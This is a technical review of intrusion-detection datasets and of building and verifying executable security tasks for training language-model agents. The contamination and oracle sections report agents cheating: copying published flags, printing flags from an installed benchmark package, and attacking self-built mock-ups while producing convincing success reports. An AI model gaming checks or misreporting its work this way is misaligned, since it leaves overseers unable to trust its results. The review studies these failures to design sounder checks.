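A random split into training and test data puts parts of the same attack in both sets, so a classifier can succeed by recognizing near-copies. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) found exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels even in a corrected release of CICIDS2017. Removing them left 7,695 distinct port-scan flows, compared with 159,023 in the version by Engelen and colleagues. A better test holds out whole recordings, later days or, best of all, another network. For a split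 by time, each type of attack has to occur on several days, or some types will be missing from the training data.

The documentation should list the attack tools' settings, the version of the flow software, the clock corrections and any attacks that failed. The developers should also publish the raw packets where they can. Other researchers could repair CICIDS2017 only because the institute had published its raw packets.

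### The main datasets

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produced the first widely shared datasets for DARPA in 1998 and 1999. According to KDnuggets (2007), the laboratory used a closed network, traffic generators and hand-injected attacks to imitate a medium-sized US Air Force base. The well-known KDD Cup 99 dataset comes from the 1998 recordings. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh objected that the laboratory had published little about how it validated the data, and that some of its methods may have biased the results. These datasets are now mainly of historical interest.

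CICIDS2017 was meant to be a more realistic replacement, and a larger version, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, followed a year later. Liu, Engelen and colleagues audited both in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022). A repaired version is a better choice for anyone who still needs these datasets. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists three: Improved CIC-IDS2017, Improved CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and LYCOS-IDS2017.

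Two other collections contain far more detail about individual machines. In 2015, Los Alamos National Laboratory released anonymized records from its internal network. DARPA's OpTC dataset, recorded in 2019, covers about a thousand Windows machines on a test network. The table compares these collections with more recent ones.

| Dataset | Origin | Size | Labels | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
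| DARPA 1998–99 | Imitation of an Air Force base | Nine weeks, then five | Known injected attacks | Little published validation; very old |
| Los Alamos, 2015 | Real internal network | 58 days; about 1.6 billion events | Logins by a red team | Anonymized; other attacks would have no label |
| CICIDS2017 | Test network | Five days; 2.8 million flows | Address and time | Broken flows and wrong labels; use a corrected version |
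| OpTC, 2019 | Test network | Over 17 billion events | The red team's written log | Users must work out the label of each event |
| AIT Log Data Set 2.0, 2022 | Eight test networks | Four to six days each | Line by line | Same attack stages in all eight |
| CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, 2026 | Test network of connected devices | 3.6 million flows | Flow by flow | Each attack type has its own recording period |
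| Multi-source logs, 2026 | Simulated attacks with real tools | 870 sessions; about 2.3 million events | Attack technique for each entry | Only 70 attack sessions |

For a detector that reads a company's logs, the AIT dataset, from the Austrian Institute of Technology, is a better starting point than CICIDS2017 because it has logs from mail servers, file shares and firewalls as well as network traffic. The data theft starts near the beginning of the recording. According to *DeepChronos* (2026), the dataset's creators did this deliberately, to challenge detectors that assume the first days are free of attacks. A model of attack stages may therefore learn that theft comes before scanning. Because the stages are otherwise the same on all eight networks, holding one network out tests the detector on new background traffic but not on a new kind of attack.

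The newest dataset in the table, from *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* (2026), combines system, network and browser events. Its labels cover 53 techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue across 70 attack sessions, so there may be few examples of each technique.

### High scores that vanish elsewhere

A classifier learns whatever separates attacks from normal traffic in its training data, including accidental differences in how they were recorded, which researchers call shortcuts. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) measures the effect of shortcuts in CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a dataset whose recording began with normal traffic and continued with one type of attack after another over the following days.

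The researchers trained LightGBM, a classifier based on decision trees, on 55 measures of how each flow behaved, such as its duration and packet sizes. When they added six timestamps, its recall for ARP spoofing rose from 36 to 99.5 per cent. In this attack, an intruder diverts traffic between other machines through their own computer. The classifier could learn the dates of the ARP recordings, in which 86 per cent of flows were attacks. Recall stayed at 35 per cent for a simple linear classifier, which cannot single out a period in the middle of a date range.

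Roy and Minu kept test recordings separate from training recordings, but the classifier could still use dates as a shortcut because recordings of the same attack came from the same period. They did not test the classifier on a second network, where the dates of one recording session could not help it.

The effect of a shortcut on a model's score is hard to predict. Excluding ARP spoofing, 99.5 per cent of the attack flows came from a single machine, yet removing all the addresses lowered LightGBM's average F1 score only from 88.4 to 88.1 per cent. Removing port numbers and application data as well raised it to 92.6 per cent, but that improvement may be due to chance, because scores varied by about eight points between the three runs.

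Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, found a more extreme case when they retested CADE, a program that recognizes new kinds of attack. On the original CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data, its F1 score for one unfamiliar attack, Infiltration, was 0.9999 with timestamps and 0.0537 without them. On corrected data the score was above 0.99 with or without timestamps, so errors in the original data also contributed to the drop. But for password guessing, the score on the corrected data was only 0.50 with timestamps and zero without them.

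Testing a detector on another dataset shows more directly whether it has learned anything general. Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), in *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, trained four classifiers and tested them across four datasets. According to Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, nearly perfect scores within a dataset fell to chance level on the others. The four datasets are original and corrected versions of CICIDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so the test covers only two networks.

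Hakim and colleagues also tried to remove a shortcut by replacing exact port numbers with a few broad ranges, but their classifiers then relied on the ranges. The most influential range was 96 times as common in the training attacks as in the attacks on one test network, and 435 times as common as in the attacks on the other.

### When attacks are rare

A detector can do well on every network and still overwhelm the defender with false alarms. Suppose a network produces a million events, of which 20 are malicious, and the detector has a recall of 99 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. On average, it flags 19.8 of the malicious events and about 1,000 normal ones. Only about 2 per cent of these roughly 1,020 alerts are real, and an analyst who spends five minutes on each would need 85 hours to check them all.

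In general, if a share $p$ of events is malicious, the recall is $R$ and the false-alarm rate is $F$, then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}.$$

A balanced dataset, with as many attacks as normal events, makes a detector look more precise than it would be on a network where attacks are rare. With 10,000 of each, a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks and flags 0.1 per cent of normal events would raise 9,900 true alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of 99.9 per cent. On a network with 20 malicious events in a million, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 50,000 for half its alerts to be real.

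Balanced data can still be useful for training, because the classifier sees enough attacks to learn from. *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) builds such a training set from the AIT logs. But the classifier's probabilities then need correcting for the real share of attacks:

$$\text{real odds} = \text{odds on balanced data} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a classifier trained on balanced data assigns an event a 99 per cent probability of being malicious, the odds are 99 to 1. The formula reduces these odds to about 0.002 to 1 for the example network, or a probability of about 0.2 per cent.

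The test data should keep the natural proportion of attacks. When Hakim and colleagues switched from balanced to natural proportions, which of the two test networks looked harder could change. Even those natural proportions, 10.6 and 7.3 per cent, are thousands of times higher than the one in the example.

Grouping the same alerts by machine can also help the defender spot an attack. If the million events come from 1,000 machines, each machine has about one false alarm. If all 20 malicious events are on one machine, that machine has about 21 alerts and stands out. In practice, false alarms are less evenly spread, because a scheduled scan can set off dozens at once.

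An agent that can shut machines down disrupts service when it overreacts to false alarms. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, a rule-based defender acted on every alert during two-hour attacks on a network of 37 machines. It stopped the attacker but caused a high loss of service. One of the reinforcement-learning agents consistently kept the combined harm from the attack and lost service lower. Five people with experience in log analysis did better still because they handled false alarms better.

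### Learning a policy from logs

A log contains only the results of the actions someone took. If an analyst left the web server running after an alert and the intruder copied the database, nobody can tell from the log whether isolating the server would have prevented it. Replaying the log with a different action does not help, because the intruder's recorded actions continue as though the server were still connected.

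Comparing similar cases can be misleading because analysts usually have reasons for what they do. Suppose they isolated a server after 50 alerts, and intruders stole data in 30 of those cases. They waited after another 950 alerts, and 19 of those ended in theft. Isolation seems to raise the risk of theft from 2 to 60 per cent, probably because the analysts isolated servers that already looked compromised. If the log does not include what made them suspicious, a learning algorithm cannot correct for it.

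Standard reinforcement learning tends to make matters worse. Many algorithms estimate a value $Q(o, a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ on observation $o$. They repeatedly move it towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $o'$ is the next observation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The maximum picks out the actions whose values are too high by mistake. In a live environment, the agent tries such an action, gets a disappointing result and lowers the estimate. With only a log, the mistake remains and spreads to earlier steps.

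Offline methods therefore keep the agent close to the recorded actions or make it pessimistic about rare ones. A simple pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of recorded cases $n(o, a)$ grows:

$$Q_{\text{cautious}}(o, a) = Q(o, a) - \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(o, a)}}$$

Suppose waiting has an estimated value of −1.0 from 400 cases, and isolating the machine has an estimated value of −0.2 from four. With $\beta = 2$, the cautious values are −1.1 for waiting and −1.2 for isolating, so the agent waits. If 100 cases supported the same estimate for isolating, its cautious value would be −0.4, and the agent would isolate the machine. The rule excludes actions with no recorded cases, so the agent cannot discover a good response that no analyst tried. CyGIL instead fills such gaps with a guess, which is riskier for defenders than for attackers. Li and colleagues found that the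 gaps had little apparent effect on their attackers' results over 25 training sessions.

On a range, developers can avoid some of these gaps when they make the recording. They can have a competent defender choose a random action in a small share of steps, and log the probability of every choice. This also makes it possible to estimate how well a new policy would do. For a single decision, the estimate from $n$ recorded cases is

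$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid o_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid o_i)} \, r_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the probability that the recorded defender would choose the action and $\pi$ is the probability under the new policy. If the recorded defender isolated the server after 5 per cent of alerts and the new policy always does so, each recorded isolation counts 20 times. A thousand alerts then provide only about 50 useful cases.

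This works for a single choice between continuing and stopping, but not for long episodes. If the new policy isolates a machine at each of ten steps, and the recorded defender had a 5 per cent chance of doing so at each step, only one recorded episode in ten trillion would match. A policy learned offline therefore still needs testing in an emulator.

### Real or generated data

Real traffic has the right mix of users, software and false alarms, but it can include passwords, private messages and details that would help an attacker. Anonymization replaces names and addresses with codes, which preserves the record of who contacted whom, but removing the contents of messages and commands removes evidence that a detector could use. Real traffic is also hard to label, because nobody can know the intention behind every connection.

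Generated data avoids the privacy problem, and its creators know where the attacks are, but it can make detection too easy. Flood and colleagues found that every denial-of-service attack in CICIDS2017 targeted the same web page, so 97 per cent of the server's responses were within 1 per cent of the same size, which no normal traffic had. A classifier using three simple features performed as well as LUCID, a specialized detector that uses 100.

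A company can train a detector on generated attacks and measure its false alarms on the company's own traffic, which never has to leave the company. It does not need to label that traffic first. If it treats all the events in the earlier example as normal, it will count 1,020 false alarms instead of 1,000 and estimate the rate at 0.102 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The estimate would be further off if an unnoticed intruder had been active for months and produced thousands of events.

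## Building executable tasks for language-model agents

Developers train and test language-model agents on tasks that run real software, because an agent soon types a command that isn't in any log. An executable task consists of a vulnerable program or service, usually in a container, along with tools, a goal and an automatic check of the result.

The public web server on the eight-machine network would be enough for a task by itself. Its container runs the vulnerable version of WordPress, and the agent gets a terminal with a network scanner and a scripting language. The agent's instructions are to report the contents of a file that only the administrator can read, and the check compares its answer with that file. Most tasks are about this size, which is smaller than the ranges in which an attack crosses several machines.

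The software has to run because exploits rarely work on the first attempt, and the error message from a failed one often shows what to change. An attack on a program's memory may also depend on the exact distance between two stored values, which the agent can measure with a debugger but could only guess from a description.

### From solved tasks to a trained model

The simplest way to train on such tasks is to imitate successes. A capable model, the teacher, attempts each task several times, and the check discards the failures. A second model, the student, then learns to write what the teacher wrote, a form of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of successful trajectories, training minimizes

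$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $a_t$ is what the teacher wrote at step $t$ of trajectory $\tau$, $h_t$ is everything that came before, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the student would write the same.

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), which trains an agent to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary account, points out that a student trained by imitation can pick up its teacher's style without the teacher's ability. The student also sees only the situations that the teacher got into, so it has no example of how to recover from a mistake the teacher never made.

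Reinforcement learning addresses this by letting the student attempt the tasks itself and using the check to determine the reward. In the Linux project, the main reward is for verified full control, and there is an optional penalty for computing time. The designers measured time because an agent can avoid a penalty on the number of commands by combining several into one.

A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, runs several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. Attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ receives the score

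$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}.$$

Suppose two of eight attempts pass the check and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Subtracting the mean reward (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives each success a score of +1.73 and each failure a score of −0.58. Training then makes the commands in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, their rewards are identical and the student learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need many tasks that the student solves only some of the time. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on flaws from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automatic testing service for open-source software, which supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases.

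### CTF-Dojo

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, August 2025) showed that a few hundred successful attempts at capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles, were enough to improve a model. The team started with 658 challenges from a public archive that Arizona State University maintains. The archive has the files for each challenge but not a ready-made machine to run them on, and an expert can take up to an hour to set one up.

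The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, for this job. It first determines whether a challenge needs a server, as a website does, or only files, as a forensics puzzle may. The model then writes instructions for building the container, the network settings and a description of how to check the flag. Some challenges compare the answer with a scrambled copy of a fixed flag, and others create a new flag each time the container starts.

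A script checked whether each container built and ran, and whether its service responded on the expected port. The team ran the whole pipeline three times, and 650 of the 658 challenges passed every time. The paper's introduction attributes this 98 per cent success rate to manual validation, but its methods section describes an automatic test, with manual checks on a tenth of the tasks. The automatic test doesn't show that anyone can reach the flag. The two models that produced the training data solved 274 challenges, and the other 384 may include broken ones as well as hard ones.

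To get more successes, Zhuo and colleagues gave the models hints taken from solutions that contest players had published. They collected 8,361 solutions and matched 252 of them to 150 challenges. They removed the flags, added a solution to the task's instructions, and told the model to use its ideas without mentioning it. Across six models, the average number of solved challenges rose from 168 to 217. Hints help most with challenges that a model rarely solves. For example, a model that solves a challenge in 1 per cent of attempts has a 6 per cent chance of solving it at least once in six tries. If a hint raises the rate to 20 per cent, that chance rises to 74 per cent.

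Before training, the researchers deleted the hints from the trajectories. Two of the researchers read a fifth of the edited trajectories to check that the agent's reasoning did not repeat the published solution. But the agent's choices may still reflect the hint. If the solution named the flaw, the agent could go straight to it, which looks like a lucky guess once the hint is deleted. A student model that imitates many such trajectories might learn to guess early when it should be exploring.

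Before each attempt, the pipeline also randomly changed the port numbers, file paths, installed packages and timestamps, and added irrelevant code. With these changes, DeepSeek solved 217 challenges at least once in four attempts, up from 156, and another model, Qwen3-Coder, solved 211, up from 169. A likely reason, which the paper mentions, is that some containers had faulty settings and a new random configuration sometimes worked. The paper also credits variety with preventing overfitting to details of the environment, but nobody trained the models between attempts in this experiment, so they had no chance to overfit.

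The models produced 1,006 successful trajectories. The researchers kept at most two per challenge, so that easy ones would not dominate, and dropped those that were too long, which left 486. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3, a family of openly available models, and tested them on 323 challenges from three collections. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.9 per cent, up from 22.0 per cent before fine-tuning and slightly more than the 30.3 per cent solved by DeepSeek, one of its teacher models. The gain amounts to about 32 more challenges, half of them from InterCode-CTF, a collection for secondary-school students.

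These scores are now far from the best. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 17.5 per cent of Cybench, the professional-level collection, while Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a score of 93 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. That model is far more capable to begin with, so comparing the two reveals little about the training method. The method's main result is the improvement from so few examples.

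### Cyber-Zero and invented outputs

In *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the same team had already tried training without containers. One language model plays the contestant and another plays the terminal. The contestant is given only the challenge, while the terminal model is also given a published solution and the flag. The terminal model makes up a plausible output for every command and adds a short hint when the contestant gets stuck. The 6,188 published solutions yielded 9,464 trajectories short enough to train on.

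| Qwen3 model | Untrained | CTF-Dojo (486 trajectories) | Cyber-Zero (9,464 trajectories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| 14 billion parameters | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| 32 billion parameters | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

Cyber-Zero scored higher at every model size, with gains of up to 11.4 points, but it used 19 times as many trajectories as CTF-Dojo. At the largest size, CTF-Dojo achieved most of the same gain. Nobody has compared the two methods with equal numbers of trajectories, so it is unclear how much a real container adds to each trajectory.

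The main objection to Cyber-Zero is that nothing checks the invented outputs, and the paper acknowledges that they may be unrealistic. Its filter accepts a trajectory only if the contestant finds the correct flag. In a container, the flag appears only when the attack works, but Cyber-Zero's terminal model already has the flag and could print it after a command that would have failed on a real machine. A second filter compares the trajectory with the published solution, but it cannot confirm, for example, that a decryption command would have printed the characters shown.

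The improvement is nevertheless real, because the researchers tested the trained models in working containers. Part of it probably comes from general habits, such as issuing one valid command at a time and continuing after an error. A 7-billion-parameter model already tuned for software engineering solved no challenges before the training and 16.7 per cent afterwards. A related model of the same size solved 10.8 per cent without the training, so the first model's initial failure was probably due more to trouble with the interface than to a lack of security knowledge.

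### Turning vulnerability records into tasks

Contest archives contain a limited number of puzzles, but new flaws in real software appear every day. The public CVE list, which assigns a number to each known vulnerability, gained 7,152 entries in December 2025 alone. An entry may contain little more than a description and some links, so building a task from one requires finding the source code, rebuilding the vulnerable version and triggering the flaw. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 5 to 24 hours for an expert to do this, and describes a team of language-model agents that does it in 48 minutes on average.

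**Finding vulnerability records.** *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on three sources, from easiest to hardest: ARVO, a collection of over 6,100 OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities with containers for the versions before and after the fix; other OSS-Fuzz reports; and ordinary CVE entries. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a general-purpose model from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several Chinese universities, adds notices from software vendors and incident-response teams. Agents compare each notice with the patch and the source code to confirm the project and exact versions.

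**Rebuilding both versions.** For some OSS-Fuzz reports, the developers know which change introduced the flaw but not which one fixed it. Yang and colleagues find the fix by binary search. They test a version halfway between a vulnerable one and a fixed one, keep the half of the changes that contains the fix, and repeat. Searching 1,000 changes takes about ten builds.

The Sage pipeline then tests each pair of versions with a normal input, which must work in both, and an attack input, which must trigger the flaw only in the vulnerable version. Without the normal input, a task could wrongly look valid because its patched version failed to start and so resisted the attack.

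**Filtering.** Yang and colleagues give a model extra clues about each flaw and discard the flaws it can trigger by writing the input directly. The remaining tasks require the agent to investigate. Luo and colleagues show why developers should also check the finished tasks by hand. Their system tried to rebuild 554 recent vulnerabilities and reported 499 successes, but 187 of these failed a manual check, leaving 312 sound tasks, or 56 per cent of the candidates. The paper's headline rate is 66.2 per cent because it excludes cases that no system could have reproduced.

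The most common fault, found in 94 cases, was a mock-up in place of the real software. In 42 of these the real source code was unavailable, but in others the agents took a shortcut. One agent built a mock-up because it judged the program too complex, and the agents that should have caught this accepted its explanation. The researchers later told a checking model to ignore such explanations and judge only the files. The model's verdicts then matched those of human reviewers in all 500 cases they tested.

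A finished task from Luo and colleagues includes instructions written like a user's bug report, the files that build the containers, a reference solution and two sets of tests. One set checks that the software still works, and the other checks whether the vulnerability is present. The agent that builds the containers never sees the tests or the solution, so it cannot fake the expected results. Sage keeps the solving agent, the target software and the scoring program separate, so the agent cannot read the answers or change its score.

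The published effects on trained models are uneven:

| Pipeline | Training tasks | Model trained | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Factory | Over 1,000 | Qwen3-32B | Repairing recent flaws (LiveCVEBench) | 5.3% | 35.8% |
| CyberFactory | Number not given | Qwen 3.5, 397 billion parameters | Triggering known flaws (CyberGym) | 29.6% | 58.1% |
| Sage S2.1 Flash | Number not given | Sage, 320 billion parameters | No security test among 33 benchmarks | – | – |

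Luo and colleagues trained their model on about 4,000 trajectories from Claude Opus 4.5. A copy trained on the same number of trajectories from ordinary terminal tasks scored 21.7 per cent on security repairs, so more than half of the improvement could come from general practice with a terminal. The security tasks added another 14 points. The fully trained model narrowly beat Claude Sonnet 4.5's 34.4 per cent in the same agent software, but Sonnet scored 38.1 per cent in different software.

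CyberFactory's model, OpenAegis, also beat two larger open models, Kimi K2.7 at 51.7 per cent and GLM 5.2 at 43.3 per cent, when all had an hour per task. GLM 5.2 had been OpenAegis's teacher. To produce more successes, Yang and colleagues gave the teacher a written procedure for inspecting code, exploring possible inputs and validating the result. GLM 5.2 then solved 46.5 per cent of tasks in 15-minute attempts, about four times as many successes per hour as before. OpenAegis follows much of the same procedure without being shown it. The paper does not include a model trained on trajectories collected without the procedure, so it does not separate the procedure's effect from that of the new tasks.

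### Contamination

A high score does not show that an agent can solve new tasks if it saw the test tasks in training or looked up solutions during the test. Knowing the project well from other tasks may also raise an agent's score, even if the flaw is new to it.

**Overlap with the test set.** CTF-Dojo's developers removed three challenges that also appeared in their tests. Cyber-Zero's developers excluded every contest that the tests drew on, which also removed other puzzles that the same organizers wrote for those events. The CyberFactory paper describes no such step, although CyberGym also draws on OSS-Fuzz flaws, so some of OpenAegis's improvement could come from flaws that appear in both sets. Developers can remove overlap only from their own data, and the model they start from may already have been trained on the solutions.

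Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, looked for signs of contamination by comparing old challenges with new ones. Three models from 2024 and 2025 solved 14.4 per cent of the challenges in NYU CTF Bench, which date from 2017 to 2023, but only 6.3 per cent of those in five contests that were still running. The live contests may have been harder. The researchers also told two of the models to rely only on their own reasoning and not on prior knowledge of the challenge, and the success rate fell from 13.6 to 9.7 per cent. They attribute the drop to contamination, but the instruction also forbade "any pre-trained knowledge", so it may have discouraged the models from using legitimate expertise.

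*AICrypto* (2025) found no such effect in 150 cryptography challenges. Models tended to do worse on the 85 with official solutions online than on the other 65. This comparison has the same weakness, because organizers may be more likely to publish solutions to hard challenges.

**Solutions online.** The evidence that agents look up answers is much more direct. When Lee and colleagues added web search to an agent, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59 to 24.07 per cent. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. The agent copied a flag in 63 of them and followed a published solution in the other 8. In one case the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the flags, and printed the one it needed. The gain corresponds to about 62 extra solutions across 180 challenges and three models, so cheating could explain all of it.

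An agent without web access can still find the answer to its task, because the history of a software project often includes the change that fixed the flaw. The Sage developers remove this history, along with copies of the code in caches and installed packages. They still caught an agent reading material about its task in software that the test program had installed, so they now also review each agent's recorded actions. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) argues for this kind of review because overall success rates cannot show which individual solutions an agent reached legitimately.

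Luo and colleagues compared each model's results on vulnerabilities published before and after the model's release. Nearly all the models did worse on the later ones. The logs suggest that the models had learned the layout of the older projects rather than memorized the fixes. Qwen3-Coder, for example, made its first successful edit after an average of 6.4 steps for the earlier vulnerabilities and 10.3 for the later ones.

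Familiarity with a project is useful to a company that wants an agent for its own software, but it makes a test of general ability too easy. If 50 tasks come from one image library and a random split puts 40 in training, the agent will have worked with the library's file format and build system before the test. Developers can avoid this by keeping all of a project's tasks on the same side of the split. They can also test on flaws published after the model's release.

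Live contests also provide fresh tasks, but a separate account for each agent would distort the rankings, so Lee and colleagues run all their agents through one team account. Their software submits only the first correct flag for each challenge and hides it from the other agents, so that each has to find it independently.

### Whether to release the tasks

An environment that trains an agent to find flaws in a company's own software also trains it to attack other people's software. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that CTF-Dojo makes it easier to build capable offensive agents. They released it because they argue that developers can use such agents to find and repair flaws first, and that open research with safeguards will strengthen defence in the long run. They also expect these capabilities to spread soon regardless. Yang and colleagues add that publishing the whole pipeline makes a model's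 origins and limitations easier to audit. Other researchers could use the published pipeline to check whether the training and test tasks overlap.

The case against release is stronger for trained models and successful trajectories than for the tasks alone. Someone who has only the containers still needs a capable model to solve them, whereas CTF-Dojo's 486 trajectories already contain solutions, and a trained model is ready to use. Yang and colleagues released OpenAegis with a warning that its users need verification, but nobody can verify who uses a file that anyone can download and copy.

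Luo and colleagues limited the risk of misusing CVE-Factory in three ways. They left out vulnerabilities with no official fix, altered the most dangerous attack inputs to make them harder to misuse, and allowed only research use. Each safeguard helps somewhat, but many organizations install fixes late, so attackers can still exploit vulnerabilities that have one. The Equifax attackers, for example, got in through a flaw that was already public. An agent trained on such tasks may also be able to recreate a missing attack input, since CyberFactory's tasks train agents to do this. The research licence mainly restricts people who are willing to comply with it.

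## Verifying that the agent solved the task

An oracle is the automatic check that decides whether an agent solved a task. It should accept every real solution, including ones its designers didn't anticipate, and reject accidental successes and cheating. It should also give the same verdict each time it checks the same submission. Finally, it has to run quickly, because training can require many checks. *MiMo-V2.6*, a paper on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes scoring about 25,000 attempts in every training step, across security, coding and other tasks. If each check took ten seconds, scoring would take about 70 hours of computing per step.

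In the WordPress task from the previous section, comparing the agent's answer with the protected file takes almost no time and always gives the same result. But the check would also accept an answer that the agent found in the container's build files, without attacking anything.

### Why false acceptances matter in training

Suppose an agent solves 2 per cent of its attempts, and the check accepts every real solution but also 5 per cent of the failures. In 1,000 attempts, the check accepts all 20 real solutions and 49 of the 980 failures, so about 71 per cent of the rewarded attempts (49 of 69) are wrong. The same arithmetic applies to intrusion detectors when attacks are rare. If the agent solved half its attempts, only about 5 per cent of the rewards from the same check would be mistaken. For nine out of ten rewards to be right at a 2 per cent success rate, the check could accept no more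 than about one failure in 440.

Training can make this worse, because it reinforces the commands that led to a false success just as it reinforces those that led to a real one. If cheating is easier than solving the task, the agent will cheat more often and $f$ will rise. A check that worked well on the untrained agent may therefore fail later. Wrongly rejecting a real solution also does harm by discouraging a correct approach, but it does not teach the agent to cheat.

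### Flags, system state, crashes and judges

Most checks look for a flag, a system change or a crash, or use a language model to judge the evidence. The table lists typical mistakes for each type of check.

| Check | Might wrongly accept | Might wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | A flag copied from a published solution | A real break-in that never reaches the flag file |
| System state | A change that the agent made without the attack | The right result in an unexpected place |
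| Crash | A crash from a different bug | The right bug with a different symptom |
| Language-model judge | A convincing report of an attack that never ran | A valid but unusual solution |

Flags suit tasks where the goal is to gain access to something. A state check is better when the attack should change something, for example by creating an administrator account. The scoring program should read the state from outside the machine where possible, because an agent with full control of the machine could alter any record kept there.

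The right evidence also depends on the type of flaw. In *ReproBench*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce 30 flaws in the software of routers, cameras and similar devices. The evidence for a memory error was a crash. For a flaw that lets an attacker run commands, it was a side effect, such as a new file. Showing that an attacker can bypass a login required comparing requests made with and without a login.

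The agents started with only the flaw's CVE number and had to find the device's software and run it themselves. In 204 of 450 runs (45.3 per cent), they built a simulated target instead and attacked that. Many of these runs produced valid crash signals and convincing reports, so a check of the result alone could have accepted them. He and colleagues gave no credit for running the service or triggering the flaw unless the agent had used the real software. The agents that built tasks for CVE-Factory took a similar shortcut by replacing real programs with mock-ups.

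He and colleagues used a language model as the judge and required it to cite a particular file or log line for any credit it gave, which makes its decisions easier to check. They found that its verdicts still varied somewhat, especially when it had to explain why a run had failed. *MiMo-V2.6* rejects such judges for its security tasks because they can give different verdicts on the same input.

A majority vote helps only if the judge's mistakes are independent. With an error rate of 10 per cent, three independent verdicts would give a wrong majority 2.8 per cent of the time. But if a misleading report produces the same wrong verdict every time, voting makes no difference.

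### CyberGym's two-build rule

CyberGym, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether an agent can reproduce a known bug. It has 1,507 tasks from 188 open-source projects. In the main version, the agent receives the source code of a vulnerable program and a short description of the bug, and has to produce an input file that triggers it.

Both the vulnerable program and a patched version contain sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program at a memory error and print a report. The report gives the type of error and the chain of function calls that led to it. If $V$ is the vulnerable build and $F$ is the patched ("fixed") one, the score for an input $p$ is

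$$S(p) = \mathbf{1}[p \text{ crashes } V] \times \mathbf{1}[p \text{ does not crash } F],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. An input therefore counts only if it crashes the vulnerable build and not the patched one. The patched build is supposed to exclude crashes from other bugs, because these should still happen after the patch. Yang and colleagues claim that the rule excludes inputs that crash the program for incidental reasons.

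Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, found exceptions. One task concerns a bug in how HarfBuzz, a program that arranges text on a page, reads certain font tables. The agent's input contained no such table. It triggered a different bug elsewhere in the program, where the code used an index without checking it. The patched build also included an unrelated fix for that second bug, so the input crashed only the vulnerable build and the rule wrongly accepted it.

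The rule can also reject a correct input. In a task on rawspeed, which reads camera images, the official patch added a missing check for red and blue pixels but not for green ones. The agent's input crashed the vulnerable build in the right place but scored zero because it also crashed the patched build, apparently through the code for green pixels.

### Matching the type and location of the crash

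*MiMo-V2.6* cites both problems as reasons to avoid the two-build rule, and uses only the vulnerable build. An input counts if its crash report shows the same type of error as the original report, such as a heap buffer overflow, and the same innermost function in the call chain that belongs to the project itself. This comparison takes little compute, always gives the same answer for the same report, and does not depend on the quality of a patch.

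The MiMo rule would reject the HarfBuzz input because the crash was in the wrong part of the program, but it would probably accept the rawspeed input, which caused a crash in the right place.

The MiMo rule can instead accept an input that triggers the wrong bug. Suppose a function copies a title field and an author field from a file without checking their lengths, and the known bug concerns the title. An overlong author field could cause the same type of error in the same function, so the MiMo rule would accept it. If the patch had repaired only the title field, the input would crash both builds, and the two-build rule would correctly reject it.

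The MiMo rule can also reject an input that triggers the right bug but crashes the program elsewhere. Ding and Wu describe a bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, that leaves a pointer to memory the program no longer owns. Where the program crashes depends on when it uses the pointer. One agent's input triggered this bug but caused a crash in a different function from the one in the original report. The two-build rule accepted the input, but the MiMo rule would have rejected it.

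Such cases may be common. Ding and Wu compared crash reports by the type of error and the three innermost project functions. They judged 1,187 of the accepted inputs to be correct, but only 782 had matching reports. The other 405, about a third, needed closer examination. The MiMo rule compares only one function, so it would probably reject fewer of them.

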